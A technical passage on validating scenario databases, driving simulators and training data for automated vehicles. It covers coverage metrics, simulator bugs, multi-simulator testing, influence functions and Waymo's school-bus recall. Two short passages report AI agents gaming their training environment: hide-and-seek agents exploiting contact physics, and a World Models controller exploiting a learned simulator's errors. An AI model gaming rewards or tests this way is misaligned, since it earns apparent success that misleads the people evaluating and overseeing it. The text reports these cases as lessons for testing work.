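For n = 1, it was about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the time, no vehicle's behaviour fitted any of the ten categories. The researchers note that adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100% without adding any recordings. A single category as vague as "driving on a motorway" would have the same effect.

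**Actor-based coverage** is the share of relevant vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It equals |A ∩ B| / |A|, where A is the set of relevant vehicles and B is the set of vehicles with a main part. Coverage reached 100% only when "relevant" meant vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. When the limit was 15 metres, A included some vehicles two places ahead in a traffic jam, and those vehicles had no main part in any scenario category.

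**Actor-over-time coverage** also considers how long each vehicle is part of a scenario. For each relevant vehicle a, Tₐ is the set of moments at which it is relevant, and K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that include it at moment t:

coverage = (1 / |A|) × Σₐ [ (1 / |Tₐ|) × Σₜ min(1, K(a, t)) ].

If two cars are each near the tested car for 10 seconds, and the scenarios include one of them for all 10 seconds and the other for only 4, actor-based coverage is 100% but actor-over-time coverage is 70%.

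The last three measures use the recorded moments or vehicles as the denominator, so they cannot show what the recordings lack. A motorcycle that the tracking software missed appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. False detections can raise the result, because the seconds they span count as covered. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data contain all relevant details, and they leave measuring completeness to future research.

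Adding recordings from other places would help, but many scenario databases cover only one region and use their own format. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European project, SYNERGIES, which is connecting such databases and developing measures of coverage across them. A pooled count of cut-ins will mean little unless the databases use the same criteria for when a lane change counts as a cut-in.

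A count of concrete scenarios can also be high because many are nearly the same. Putze and colleagues measure how far apart two scenarios are by comparing the positions, speeds and accelerations of all vehicles over time. They combine these distances into one figure for the diversity of the whole set. Measuring diversity matters for abstract scenarios, where a program solves the constraints repeatedly and must avoid its earlier solutions, because a new solution may differ from the last one by only a few centimetres.

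### Errors of form and errors of meaning

A computer can check a scenario file much as it checks program code. ASAM, an industry association for automotive standards, maintains the scenario format OpenSCENARIO and the road format OpenDRIVE. ASAM started a project to define checker rules because the OpenSCENARIO standard contained ambiguities and tools followed it to different degrees. *Annex C* to the standard now defines these rules as "semantic and syntactic requirements" and gives each an identifier.

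The ASAM Quality Checker, an open-source program developed by experts from 24 companies, applies such rules. Users choose which checks to run and can add their own in any programming language. ASAM's *Proposal Workshop* listed formal correctness, geometry, physical properties and data integrity as the intended scope. A team could, for example, write a check that calculates the braking each cut-in requires and flags any above 8 m/s².

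An error of form breaks the rules of the format, for instance by omitting a speed or referring to an undefined vehicle. An error of meaning leaves a valid file that describes the wrong events, such as a cut-in at 10 metres where the engineer meant 100. Some errors fall between the two, where the grammar is correct but the content is contradictory. *OSC2Runner* (2026) describes a tool for the newer OpenSCENARIO 2 that can reject some of these files. It first registers all the names in a file, then reads the file again to link each name to its definition and check the constraints that apply. Such checks cannot determine which distance the engineer intended.

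A correct scenario file can also produce different events in different simulators. Schuldes and colleagues found that many tools support only part of OpenSCENARIO and may interpret it differently. An inspector should therefore watch the scenario run in the simulator the team will use.

### Scenarios written by language models

When language models write scenarios from text, the gap between form and meaning is easier to measure, because researchers can compare each scenario with its source. In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 13 language models to turn 123 descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, American crash data and a public driving benchmark into programs for the CARLA driving simulator. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 94 programs that ran. None of the five open models produced more than two that ran.

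A person then compared each scenario that ran with its description. The programs made with Gemini 3 Flash scored 96% for weather and light and 91% for the road, but only 58% for static and moving objects, which include the vehicles and pedestrians that create the danger. An older method, ChatScene, got 37 programs to run with the same model and scored 8% for objects. All of these programs would have passed a check that only tests whether the file runs. The scores are for newly written scenarios, so they do not show the error rate in public scenario sets that teams already use.

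*Text2Scenario* (2025) reports that 87% of the scenarios written with GPT-4 ran, compared with nearly 100% for human experts. Some failed because a model used a component that did not exist in the library, and others because they combined values that were each permitted but contradicted one another. The 87% is not comparable with Gao and colleagues' 76%, because the descriptions and methods differ. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) identifies inconsistent measures as a recurring weakness of this research and tests automatic scores against the judgement of 11 experts.

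Some safeguards prevent invalid scenarios by substituting values that may not match the description. If Chat2Scenic is less than 60% confident about the map, weather or vehicle models in a description, it uses default values, including clear weather at noon. A description of fog that the model misreads can therefore become a scenario in sunshine that runs without an error message. *PlannerForge* (2026) also replaces some invalid values with defaults, although it limits the possible damage by leaving roads and vehicle movements to conventional software. Its format check can reject a traffic density that does not exist, but it cannot detect "heavy" where the user asked for "light". A log of every default would at least show inspectors which substituted values to check.

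The model can also check its own work. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), a model compares its draft with the sketch and summary of a crash and corrects any differences. This can catch a wrong number of lanes, but a model that has misread the sketch once may misread it again.

Conventional software can check a scenario's meaning if the designers know which condition matters. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a system that creates variants of scenarios in which a driving system has already failed. Before running a variant, it checks that vehicles are on the road and do not overlap unrealistically with the tested car, and that the route is possible. If the original failure involved a red light, it also checks that the new route still passes through an area with traffic lights. Without this check, the car could pass the variant because it never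 met a traffic light.

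## Checking simulators and simulated data

Even a fully correct scenario can give a wrong result if the simulator moves the car wrongly. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated car that turned left at a junction, drifted wide of its path and crashed into a building. The driving software had sent commands to steer further and further left, but the CARLA simulator had not applied them properly.

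That crash was a false failure, but a faulty simulator can also hide a real failure. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h and a pedestrian is 29 metres ahead when the brakes take hold. If the simulated tyres allow braking of 9 m/s², the car stops after 27.4 metres and passes the test. If the real car can brake at only 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h.

A component trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's faults. Training by trial and error is particularly risky because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a reward in the simulator. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated players learned hide-and-seek this way. Some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle, and some hiders learned to force the ramps out of the play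 area. Both moves exploited the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Similarly, a driving controller trained in a simulator where tyres never slide could learn to take bends too fast.

### The parts of a simulation database

Each part of a simulation database can have its own kinds of defects. The blocked lane in the table below comes from one of CARLA's maps, where Kim and colleagues found gas tanks standing in a dead end. The other defects in the table are invented examples.

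| Part | Typical defect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The map lists a blocked dead end as an open lane | Send a simple test vehicle along every lane and log where it gets stuck |
| Object models | All pedestrians are upright adults | Count the models by size, posture and clothing, and compare the counts with the ODD |
| Sensor models | Camera images lack the real camera's glare and noise | Photograph a known scene, rebuild it in the simulator and compare the two images |
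| Physics | Tyres grip a wet road as well as a dry one | Repeat braking and cornering tests for which measurements exist |
| Traffic behaviour | Other drivers never brake late | Compare gaps, speeds and braking with recorded traffic |
| Timing | Images reach the driving software late when the computer is busy | Log the simulated time at which the software receives each image |
| Automatic labels | A pedestrian completely hidden behind a van gets a box | Draw the boxes on the images and count the visible pixels in each |

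Some physics checks need only a formula. On a flat bend, the highest speed at which a car can drive without sliding is v = √(μ × r × g), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, r the radius of the bend and g the acceleration of gravity. For μ = 0.8 and a radius of 25 metres, v is 14 metres per second. If the simulated car takes this bend at 20 metres per second without sliding, its coefficient of friction is at least 1.6, far higher than that of ordinary tyres.

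*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) used a driving program that plans its speed with a formula that includes friction. The researchers had to estimate the friction value for their simulator, BeamNG, by trial and error. An inspector should ask for such values in writing.

Automatic labelling avoids an annotator's occasional mistakes, but a wrong rule affects every image it labels. A simulator can also label test runs as passed or failed. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) contains the results of 32,580 lane-keeping tests in BeamNG, of which 19,926 passed and 12,654 failed, with readings from 81 simulated sensors. The result of each test depends on a threshold for how far the car may leave its lane, which the researchers set at 0.5 to get a fairly balanced mix of passes and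 failures. That balance is useful for training a classifier, but a threshold chosen to achieve it is not a safety requirement. The database also stores the car's path, so a team can apply its own limit.

An inspector can also look for irregularities in the files, such as unexpected differences in size. One SensoDat collection holds 944 tests in 42 megabytes, and another from the same test generator holds 940 tests in 113 megabytes. Shorter roads or missing sensor readings in the smaller collection could explain the difference, so the inspector should open a few files from each collection.

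The stored results also depend on the settings. The 2022 study used BeamNG's built-in driver at three levels of risk. With the cautious driver, 26% of tests were unsafe, compared with 45% for the moderate driver and 96% for the reckless one, although the sets of roads also differed. An "unsafe" label therefore applies to a road and a driver together, and it can't be interpreted if the database omits the driver setting. The researchers trained models on these labels to predict which roads would cause a failure, and the models did worse on test results from a different driving program. The simulator version also matters. A newer version of BeamNG was not backward compatible, so the researchers had to generate an additional dataset.

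### Three bugs in CARLA

Kim and colleagues found the steering fault and the blocked lane with DriveFuzz, a tool that repeatedly changes a driving scenario by adding vehicles, pedestrians, bad weather and invisible slippery patches. After each change, it checks for collisions, traffic violations and cars that stop moving. If nothing goes wrong, it scores how recklessly the car drove and uses the score to choose further changes. The team tested two driving systems, Autoware and CARLA's own Behavior Agent, and traced the misbehaviour to 34 bugs. Three were in the CARLA simulator itself: the steering fault, the blocked lane and occasional inconsistent results. CARLA's developers had confirmed the first and third of these when the paper appeared in 2022, so the list doesn't show which bugs are in the current version.

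To find the cause of a failure, the team replayed the recorded run and checked whether the sensors read the surroundings accurately and whether the software interpreted the readings correctly, planned a feasible path and issued suitable commands. If all of these checks pass and the car still leaves its path, the simulator is the most likely cause. In the left-turn crash, the team identified the fault from the recorded steering commands.

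CARLA may have had more bugs than the three DriveFuzz found, because DriveFuzz searches for misbehaviour. It can find a fault that makes the car crash, but it is not designed to detect faults that make driving easier, such as tyres that grip too well. Finding those requires comparing the simulator with real-world measurements.

### Tests that do not repeat

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails under the same conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of flaky tests on a simulated robot, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order of events, image processing and delays in communication. Because of rounding, a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum. A simulated car may then be a fraction of a millimetre from its position in an earlier run,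 which slightly changes the camera image and may make the driving software steer differently.

Results can also vary because of the tested system. The same paper examines a lift controller that uses a partly random search to assign lifts, so its decisions vary even though the simulator is deterministic. In a driving simulation, an inspector can separate the two causes by replaying a fixed list of steering and braking commands without the driving software. If the car's path still varies, the fault is in the simulator or its connection to the command list.

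In a 2022 study, Birchler and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of their tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and discarded them. In a newer study, Osikowicz and colleagues judged one third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA to be potentially flaky because of simulator bugs and the rendering engine, among other causes, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

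These figures do not show that simulators have become less reliable. The BeamNG tests had one car on an otherwise empty road, and its driving programs had access to the shape of the road without using a camera, so variations in the images could not affect them.

A single run of a scenario is weak evidence if the outcome varies between runs. If a car leaves its lane in 20% of runs, the chance that five runs all pass is 0.8⁵, or 33%. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A team should therefore report each scenario's failure rate and the number of runs. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, expect the test method as a whole to be reproducible, so that two sets of tests with the same coverage give similar scores.

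Discarding every flaky test also removes useful evidence. A car that leaves its lane in one run out of five may be near the limit of what its controller can handle, and small variations on a real road could also make it leave its lane. Removing the variation that comes from the computer is better. DriveFuzz, for instance, ties the driving software to the simulator's clock, so the software waits for its data if the simulator takes longer than usual to draw an image.

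### The same roads in three simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator cannot reveal a simulator fault that affects every run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) therefore compares results from the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey simulators. In one example, a lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre road with three bends in each simulator. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

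The researchers tested three learned lane-keeping systems. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, ViT is a transformer, and TCP combines the camera image with points along the planned path. All three were trained on images and commands recorded while an automatic controller drove in the three simulators. Before the main experiment, the researchers ran each system ten times on each of 16 roads in every simulator. No run failed, and the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane varied by less than 0.7 metres.

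The MultiSim method starts with random roads and simulates a car driving on each one in two simulators. A run fails if the car gets more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. MultiSim then combines and alters the roads, favouring those that make the car stray far from the centre, give similar distances in both simulators, and differ in shape from roads it has already tried.

After a search of up to six hours, the researchers selected some of the roads where the car had failed in both simulators and ran the car on each road five times in the third simulator. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times. They repeated the search ten times for DAVE-2 and six times for each of the other systems.

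On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for an ordinary search in one simulator and 65% for DSS, an older method that searches separately in two simulators and exchanges the results afterwards. Failures from the single-simulator search counted as valid only if they recurred in every rerun in the other two simulators, and more than half did not.

The results behind these averages differ widely between systems. With BeamNG and Donkey as the search pair, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. Udacity did not consistently confirm the other 74% of the TCP failures on which BeamNG and Donkey agreed. BeamNG and Udacity were the best pair for TCP, with 80% valid failures, but reached only 55% for DAVE-2. A team would therefore need to try several pairs on its own system.

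The single-simulator searches usually found more failures in total. For DAVE-2, Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, so the main benefit of using two simulators was fewer false alarms. The comparison also somewhat favours MultiSim, because a failure from a single simulator had to recur in ten reruns, five in each of the other two simulators, while one from MultiSim had to recur in only five. If a car fails on a given road in 90% of runs, it has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row but only a 35% chance of failing ten times.

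The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that MultiSim could skip them. For TCP, the share of valid failures rose from 26% to 44%, while for DAVE-2 it fell from 99% to 93%. Most of the predicted disagreements were on roads that lay between the group where the car passed and the group where it failed. Near that boundary, a small difference between simulators is enough to change the result. A car that strays 2.3 metres in one simulator and 2.1 metres in another has behaved almost identically, but the first run counts as a failure and the second as a pass.

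### What agreement between simulators shows

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect of the driving system, but simulators can share a fault. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. All three simulators showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather, so their agreement provides no evidence about driving in rain. A scenario that no car could pass would also fail in all three, even if the driving system had no defect. Nobody drove a real car along the roads, so "valid" in this study means only that the simulators agreed.

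The opposite error is to dismiss a real failure because only one simulator shows it. Birchler and colleagues chose BeamNG for their 2022 study because it models the car as a soft body, which can deform. They consider rigid-body simulators too crude to reproduce crashes and inertia accurately. If they are right, BeamNG might be the only one of the three simulators to show a car sliding off the road as it would in reality. The rule would then discard the failure because the other two, Udacity and Donkey, did not show it.

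Sorokin and colleagues examined disagreements between the simulators by hand, but their findings do not show which simulator was right. In BeamNG, but not in the other two, the car often moved into the left lane shortly before the end of the road. The researchers suspect this happened because the simulators draw the scene differently. They also noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the others, which might explain why so many failures occurred only there.

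Inspectors can therefore reasonably start with failures that occur in more than one simulator, but this does not justify deleting the rest. When a failure occurs in only one simulator, an inspector can compare the cars' weight, steering and tyres across the simulators, then check whether the driving software received similar images and gave similar commands. If it is still unclear which simulator is right, the inspector can find out on a test track.

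### Comparing simulated data with recordings

Comparing a simulator with real recordings works best in steps, because errors in different parts of the simulator can cancel each other out. The inspector first rebuilds a recorded drive in the simulator and feeds the recorded steering and braking commands to the simulated car. If its path differs from the real one, the vehicle model or the road surface is wrong. Next, the inspector places the simulated car exactly where the real car was, so that errors in its motion cannot affect the sensor data, and compares that data with the recording.

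Sorokin and colleagues cite a study by Wagner and colleagues, who converted real drives into simulated scenarios and compared the two. The results differed, mainly because of offsets in the sensor models. Wagner and colleagues suggest adapting these models to the type of scenario.

Simulated images can look realistic to a person and still affect a detector differently from real ones, so a further check is to run the same detector on real and simulated images of the same scenes. If it misses 12% of the pedestrians in the real images and 3% in the simulated ones, the simulated images are too easy. Equal miss rates would not show that the two sets are equivalent, because the detector might miss people in dark clothes in the real images and people near trees in the simulated ones.

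The same problem arises with pass rates. Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios both in the simulator and on a test track, and the car fails 20 in each. If only 10 of the failures occur in the same scenarios, the simulator has missed half of the real failures and produced 10 false ones, even though the failure rates match. The team therefore has to compare the results scenario by scenario. The comparison holds only for the conditions in which the real car was measured, so braking tests on a dry track do not validate a simulated wet road.

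### Simulators learned from recordings

Some newer simulators are themselves learned world models, neural networks that predict what a car's sensors will record next from earlier recordings and the car's actions. In 2025, the self-driving company Wayve presented GAIA-2, a world model for driving video. In February 2026, Waymo introduced one that generates camera and lidar data.

World models can reproduce the appearance of real streets without anyone building each object by hand, but their training data need the same inspection as a detector's. If the recordings contain few crashes, the model may generate harmless endings to dangerous situations because most of those in its training data ended that way. If the model was trained on drives later used for testing, it may reproduce memorized streets.

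Automatic labels are also less certain when a world model generates the data. A conventional simulator can compute a pedestrian's bounding box because it placed the pedestrian in the scene. A user can ask a world model for a pedestrian at a certain position, but someone still has to check that one appears in the image and stays there in the next frames.

Ha and Schmidhuber showed in *World Models* (2018) how a controller can exploit errors in a learned simulator. They trained a controller entirely inside a learned simulator of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever completing a shot. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the simulator but fewer than 200 in the actual game, no better than random play. When the researchers made the simulator's predictions more random, this way of moving stopped working,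 and the controller survived for about 1,100 steps in the actual game.

An inspector can give a world model commands that careful drivers rarely give, such as steering towards a parked car, and check whether a collision follows. If the parked car vanishes or moves aside, the model is unfit for testing emergency manoeuvres, however realistic its images look. Recordings alone cannot provide this check.

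### What regulators ask of a simulation

A manufacturer seeking European approval for a fully automated vehicle has to justify its simulations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out five properties by which authorities judge whether a simulation is credible: what the tool can simulate and what risks follow from its limits, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users have, and whether it suits the ODD and the system under test. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

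On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". They must also provide evidence from test tracks and real traffic as well as simulation.

The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. WAM expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, in The Korea Herald, reports that the secretary of the responsible UN working party gave the date as January 2027.

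GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from two weeks before the vote that would require manufacturers to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. If a simulator had no model of wet roads, for example, the manufacturer would have to say so, and the authority could then ask for track tests in the rain.

Regulators are still discussing what "credible" means in practice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a guide that explains the rules with examples and covers the credibility of simulations. The UN working party was reviewing a revised version in September 2026. Regulators also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop where participants listed uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility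 among the points they still had to agree on.

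## Tracing a failure back to the data

Some inspections start from a failure, such as a car that did not brake for a pedestrian. Engineers then work backwards to find the cause, which may or may not be in the data.

### From a missed pedestrian to a tested cause

Suppose a car's detector misses a woman with an umbrella on a rainy evening. The engineers first try to reproduce the failure by running the same version of the detector, with the same settings, on the recorded images. If it misses her again, they can repeat the error to study it. If it detects her, the cause is more likely to be in the timing, the hardware or the later processing.

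A single missed detection has too many features that could matter, such as the rain, the person's umbrella and the lorry behind them, so the engineers collect similar failures and look for a shared condition. If 48 of 80 missed people (60%) had umbrellas, the engineers need to compare that with the share among people the detector found in the same weather. If that share was also 60%, umbrellas probably don't explain the misses, but if it was 5%, they are a good candidate.

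Next, the engineers search the training data for people with umbrellas. They might find only 40 in 100,000 images, or 2,000 but with half of them unlabeled, or 2,000 who are all standing at bus stops. They would collect more images of people with umbrellas in the first case, correct the labels in the second, and add images from other places in the third.

So far the engineers have found only a correlation. Every dataset is short of many things, so a search for a shortage will often find one even if it didn't cause the failure. The detector may miss people with umbrellas because an umbrella hides the head and shoulders, and more examples might not help. To test whether the shortage is the cause, the team has to change the data, retrain the detector with everything else kept the same, and check whether the failure disappears.

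If the team adds 2,000 images of people with umbrellas, it should also train a comparison version with 2,000 extra images of people without umbrellas on rainy evenings. Otherwise, any improvement could come from having more data or more rain. It should train each version several times, because two training runs on the same data can produce different detectors. With five runs of each version, there are 252 ways to choose the top five of the ten detectors, so if the umbrella images made no difference, the five detectors trained with them would have a 1 in 252 chance of taking the top five places.

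The team also needs new test images. If it added the 80 original failures to the training data, the model could do well on them just by memorising them.

### How a repair can cause new failures

Retraining can also change how the detector handles objects unrelated to umbrellas, because the network uses many of the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the old detector missed 40 of 1,000 cyclists in a test set and the new one misses 36. The new detector may have found 16 cyclists that the old one missed, but missed 12 that the old one found. If those 12 are all children close to the car, retraining could have made the car more dangerous. The team therefore has to compare the two detectors case by case.

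Training only on the new images is particularly risky, because a network can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old and new data reduces the risk. The team should also retest the whole vehicle. For example, if the new detector assigns lower confidence to every object, a filter with a fixed threshold may discard detections it used to accept.

### Grouping images by what the network used

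Engineers usually find the condition that failed images share by looking through them, which takes time and can miss combinations of conditions. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) describes two tools from the University of Luxembourg that automate much of this work. HUDD groups the images, and SEDE describes what the images in each group have in common.

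HUDD starts with the test images on which a neural network made an error. For each image, it works backwards from the network's output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to that output. The result is a heatmap, a table of these contributions for one layer. HUDD then calculates the Euclidean distance between two heatmaps.

In a layer with only four neurons, the heatmaps (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) is 0.63 from the first, so HUDD is more likely to group the first two images together. It merges the closest images and groups step by step, and stops where further splitting would no longer make the groups much tighter. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the grouping from the layer with the tightest groups.

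The groups still have no names. An engineer may notice that everyone in a group is facing left but overlook that the light also comes from one side. SEDE therefore uses a simulator whose settings, such as the angle of the head and of the light, are known. It works in four steps:

1. A search program varies the settings to produce a diverse set of images that belong to the group.
2. It looks for images within the group that also make the network fail.
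3. It looks for similar images that the network handles correctly.
4. A second program compares the settings of the failed and correct images and writes a rule that separates them.

In the paper's example, the network fails to estimate where a driver is looking when the head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. Step 3 matters because the failed images may also share features unrelated to the failure. If everyone in them has a beard but the network handles similar bearded faces correctly, the rule will not include the beard.

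Engineers can use the rule to estimate how often the dangerous condition will occur. They can also generate more images that match the rule and retrain the network on them to test whether the training data lacked such images.

The researchers evaluated SEDE on three learned components from IEE Sensing, a company that makes sensors for car interiors. The components classify the position of a driver's head or locate points on the face, which helps to detect drowsiness. Across the case studies, SEDE's rules identified conditions in which accuracy dropped by up to 80%, and retraining with images that matched the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The evaluation also compared SEDE with HUDD and a random baseline, which is essential because almost any additional images might improve a network somewhat.

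SEDE assumes that all images in a group fail for the same reason, and it can describe that reason only in terms of the simulator's settings. If drivers' sunglasses cause the errors but the simulator has no setting for sunglasses, the rule cannot mention them and may instead name a head angle that often occurs with them. HUDD's groups have pointed to causes other than missing training images, including badly defined classes and limits in what the simulator could control.

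### Estimating which training examples mattered

Another approach is to ask which training examples pushed the model towards its wrong output. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but a dataset of 100,000 images would need 100,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical formula that estimates the result without retraining:

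change in loss on t ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, t is the input on which the model failed, z is the training example to remove, and n is the number of training examples. L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L lists how the loss on one example would change if each learned number increased slightly. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the learned numbers move when an example is removed. A negative result means that removing z would reduce the loss on t, so an engineer should inspect z.

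The formula is easy to check on a model that consists of a single number. Suppose the algorithm fits this number to 100 labels with an average of 4, one of which is a mistaken 10, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. The model's output is then 4. For a test case with a correct answer of 2, ∇L(t) is 4 − 2 = 2. For the mistaken label, ∇L(z) is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the mistaken label will change the loss on the test case by (1/100) × 2 × (−6), or −0.12. Retraining without that label gives an output of 390 / 99, or about 3.94, and the loss on the test case falls by 0.119.

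Koh and Liang also tried the method on a simple model that predicted whether hospital patients with diabetes would be readmitted. They planted a defect by removing most of the children from the training data, so they knew what to look for. Only four children were left, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then wrongly predicted readmission for many children. For one such error, the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients.

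The formula is less reliable for deep networks. It assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but a deep network has many possible end points, and engineers often stop training before it reaches one. For a network with 10 million learned numbers, H has 100 trillion entries, so programs must approximate it. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

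If a driving dataset contains 100 nearly identical training frames of a wrongly labelled cyclist, removing one changes little because the other 99 remain. Each frame can get a low influence score even though the whole recording caused the error, so an inspector should estimate the influence of whole recordings. Like rankings of suspicious labels, influence estimates cannot reveal that night images are missing, although they may show which daytime images the model relied on instead.

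Two papers from 2025 address the problem with deep networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom calculate how a change in the data would have affected each step of a training run, instead of relying on the curvature at its end. They report estimates close to the results of retraining. These estimates apply only to one run with fixed starting values and a fixed order of examples, and each output studied requires a lot of computation. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues study how the data change the range of outputs across many possible runs. This is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know, because the next training run will use a different random order. Even when an estimate is good, it only identifies data that may have caused the failure, and the team still has to retrain to test this.

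### The data flywheel

Companies with large fleets make this kind of repair continuously. In a data flywheel, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, programs flag wrong predictions and labelling errors from vehicles on the road. Annotators relabel the flagged cases, and the company retrains the model and installs the new version in the fleet, which supplies the next cases. By early 2026, Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses a separate model, called a critic, to flag poor driving in over 100 million autonomous miles, and trains on these cases in a simulator.

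A flywheel can supply rare situations that a planned collection would miss, but only if its programs flag them. If the critic treats passing a stopped vehicle slowly as acceptable, it may never flag a car that passes a stopped school bus. Adding flagged cases also changes the proportions in the training data. If a team adds 5,000 scenes in which steam from manholes caused false alarms, the detector may miss more people in fog.

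The flywheel also makes causes harder to identify. A new model version may combine thousands of new scenes, corrected labels and a changed architecture. If a failure then disappears, the company does not know which change helped unless it retrains the model with each change separately.

### Waymo's cars and school buses, August 2025 to November 2026

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and has its stop arm out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a new version of its driving software, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That month, one of its cars in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, later said the car passed in front of the bus near children getting off, turned left around it and drove on. Media reports prompted the agency to open an evaluation on 17 October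 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. The company's monitoring had detected a car that, on 22 September, slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past its extended stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events, identified the behaviour behind them and changed the software. Waymo decided on 30 October not to wait for the next regular release, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

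The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reporting the updates, though some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, but Waymo refused. Four days later, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had a fix and would file a safety recall. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reported that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete.

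Waymo filed the safety recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. According to its report, the software has features that keep a car from impeding priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped or stopping for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The update made staying stopped for the school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way.

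This explanation places the fault in the car's prediction and decision-making. In the events it covers, the car had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so a failure to notice the bus is an unlikely cause. The changed prediction method may have been learned, and its training data may have included too few stopped school buses, but the report does not mention training data, and its field for describing the cause is blank. Waymo could test its explanation by replaying the recorded encounters with the old prediction method and everything else unchanged. If the cars then waited for the bus, the new method would be a cause, but Waymo would need another test to find out whether the method's training data were at fault.

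The explanation also doesn't cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so at least eight are unexplained. Atlanta's schools counted six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release cannot have caused any that happened before 20 August.

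In early December, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, as School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". The company may therefore have suspected that its cars did not recognise some buses' lights reliably, but it has not published what it found or whether it used the recordings for training. The session would also have provided only a small part of the data a detector needs, since it included only seven buses and had neither normal traffic nor a range of seasons. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

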